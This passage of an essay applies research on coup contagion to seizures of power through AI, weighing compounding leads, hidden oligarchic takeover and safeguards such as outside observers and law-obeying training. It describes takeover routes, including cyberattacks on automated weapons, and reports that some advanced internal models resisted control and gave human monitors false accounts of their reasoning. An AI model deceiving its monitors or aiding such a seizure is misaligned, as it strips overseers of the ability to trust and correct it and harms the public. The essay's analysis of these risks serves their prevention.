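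A government might take over its AI companies instead of breaking them up. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries about a private company that the police and the army can't do without. A reader, Linch, replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, and that it would concentrate power in its own way, for example by letting the executive branch decide what the most advanced models are trained to do. By nonplus's estimates, this could make matters worse, because one of the two largest routes on nonplus's list is a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. The other is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI.

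The analogy holds here because rulers who rely on a strong guard face the same difficulty, as Bazoum did in Niger. Their precautions against one group of plotters can give another group the means to seize power.

### The winners might stop everyone else

A group that seized power with AI might be able to block imitators, and would have a motive to do so, because a rival with a similar system could threaten it. Mali's junta, by contrast, had neither the means nor a reason to prevent a coup in Niger.

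*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become decisive. If two groups follow the same path of ordinary exponential growth, one that starts a year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio, but the ratio widens if the growth rate itself rises. For example, if a group's strength is proportional to 1 divided by the number of years it has left before some limit date, a leader with nine years left is 1.1 times as strong as a follower with ten. When the leader has 0.1 years left and the follower has 1.1, the leader is 11 times as strong. Real growth can't continue like this forever, but it might last long enough for the leader to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. Cyberattacks could help, because they can give the attacker control of an enemy's automated weapons as well as disable them.

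Cotra makes a similar argument about companies. In June 2026 she wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years. She thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months would become a vast difference in capability once AI greatly accelerated AI research. If progress stayed slower, several groups would have comparable systems after the first seizure, and imitation would be easier. Fast progress therefore makes a first seizure more plausible but a second one less plausible.

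One seizure would also leave little room for a second in the same country. The three companies Cotra names are all American. If the leaders of one took over the US government, leaders of the other two could only fight them for control of the same state, as Traoré did when he overthrew Damiba. Contagion in the usual sense would need a group in another country. That group would probably have a weaker AI system, though it might still be enough to take over a weaker state.

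A first seizure might also go unnoticed. In an interview with Qureshi for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. In one of her scenarios, elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people hear and believe. While it stayed hidden, a takeover like this would neither inspire anyone abroad nor provoke penalties or precautions. If it came to light years later, it would be strong evidence that such a takeover can last, since the group would already have held power for years.

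### Reward and means in late 2026

Ben Hammou and Powell's two conditions for imitation were reward and means. No group has yet seized power through AI, so nobody can judge the reward from an earlier case. That removes one source of encouragement for now, though insiders don't need an example to imagine the value of controlling a state.

The means of seizing power through AI are more concentrated than those of an ordinary coup. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders can see these results but can't use the models. Mills doesn't say how many months the gap is, so it isn't clear how quickly a rival or a government with only public models could catch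 up.

A group with the strongest model may still lack the means to seize power. Mills's sources say that the most advanced systems have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A plotter who can't rely on his system is like a colonel who doesn't know whether his battalion will follow him, with the added risk that the system will pursue aims of its own. The figures from nonplus rest on the assumption that this problem has been solved. As of late 2026 it hasn't been, which is a reason to think the means are still missing, although a reckless group could go ahead anyway.

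Mills's sources feared that executives would put profits before safety, but they did not describe a plan to seize power. In the same debate, some people in the industry want to keep future models for internal use only. That would leave fewer potential imitators outside the leading companies, but it would also give the few people inside them a larger advantage over everyone else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

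### Which safeguards the analogy favours

Penalties announced beforehand would give plotters more to lose. ECOWAS's failure to dislodge juntas that already held their capitals suggests that penalties must take effect early. For a seizure of power through AI, the most useful penalties would probably be those on anyone who helped, applied while the plotters still needed engineers and officials. The evidence for this approach is thin, because it isn't clear that the threat of sanctions deters even ordinary coups.

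Placing outside observers in AI companies would make it harder to hide an attempt to seize power. The observers could alert a government before a group had gained the upper hand, and employees who knew they were there might expect their colleagues to speak up too. That expectation matters if refusing to help is a coordination game, in which each person's choice depends on what they expect others to do. The closest evidence from coups is that arrests rise after attempts in nearby countries, but this doesn't show that vigilance prevents coups.

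Cotra proposes two rules, each with a third party to check that companies comply. One would make companies sell any model they use internally, so that none had a private lead. This rule resembles counterbalancing, which has no clear record of preventing coups. It would also make companies sell models that many employees consider too dangerous to release. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing advanced capabilities among several independent groups, which needn't mean selling them to everyone.

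Her other rule would require companies to train AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. Of these safeguards, it has the clearest counterpart in a coup, the soldier who refuses an illegal order. Singh uses interviews to make a good case that coups depend on what such soldiers do. The interviews can't show whether training would make an AI system refuse as reliably, and Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have given human monitors a false account of their reasoning.
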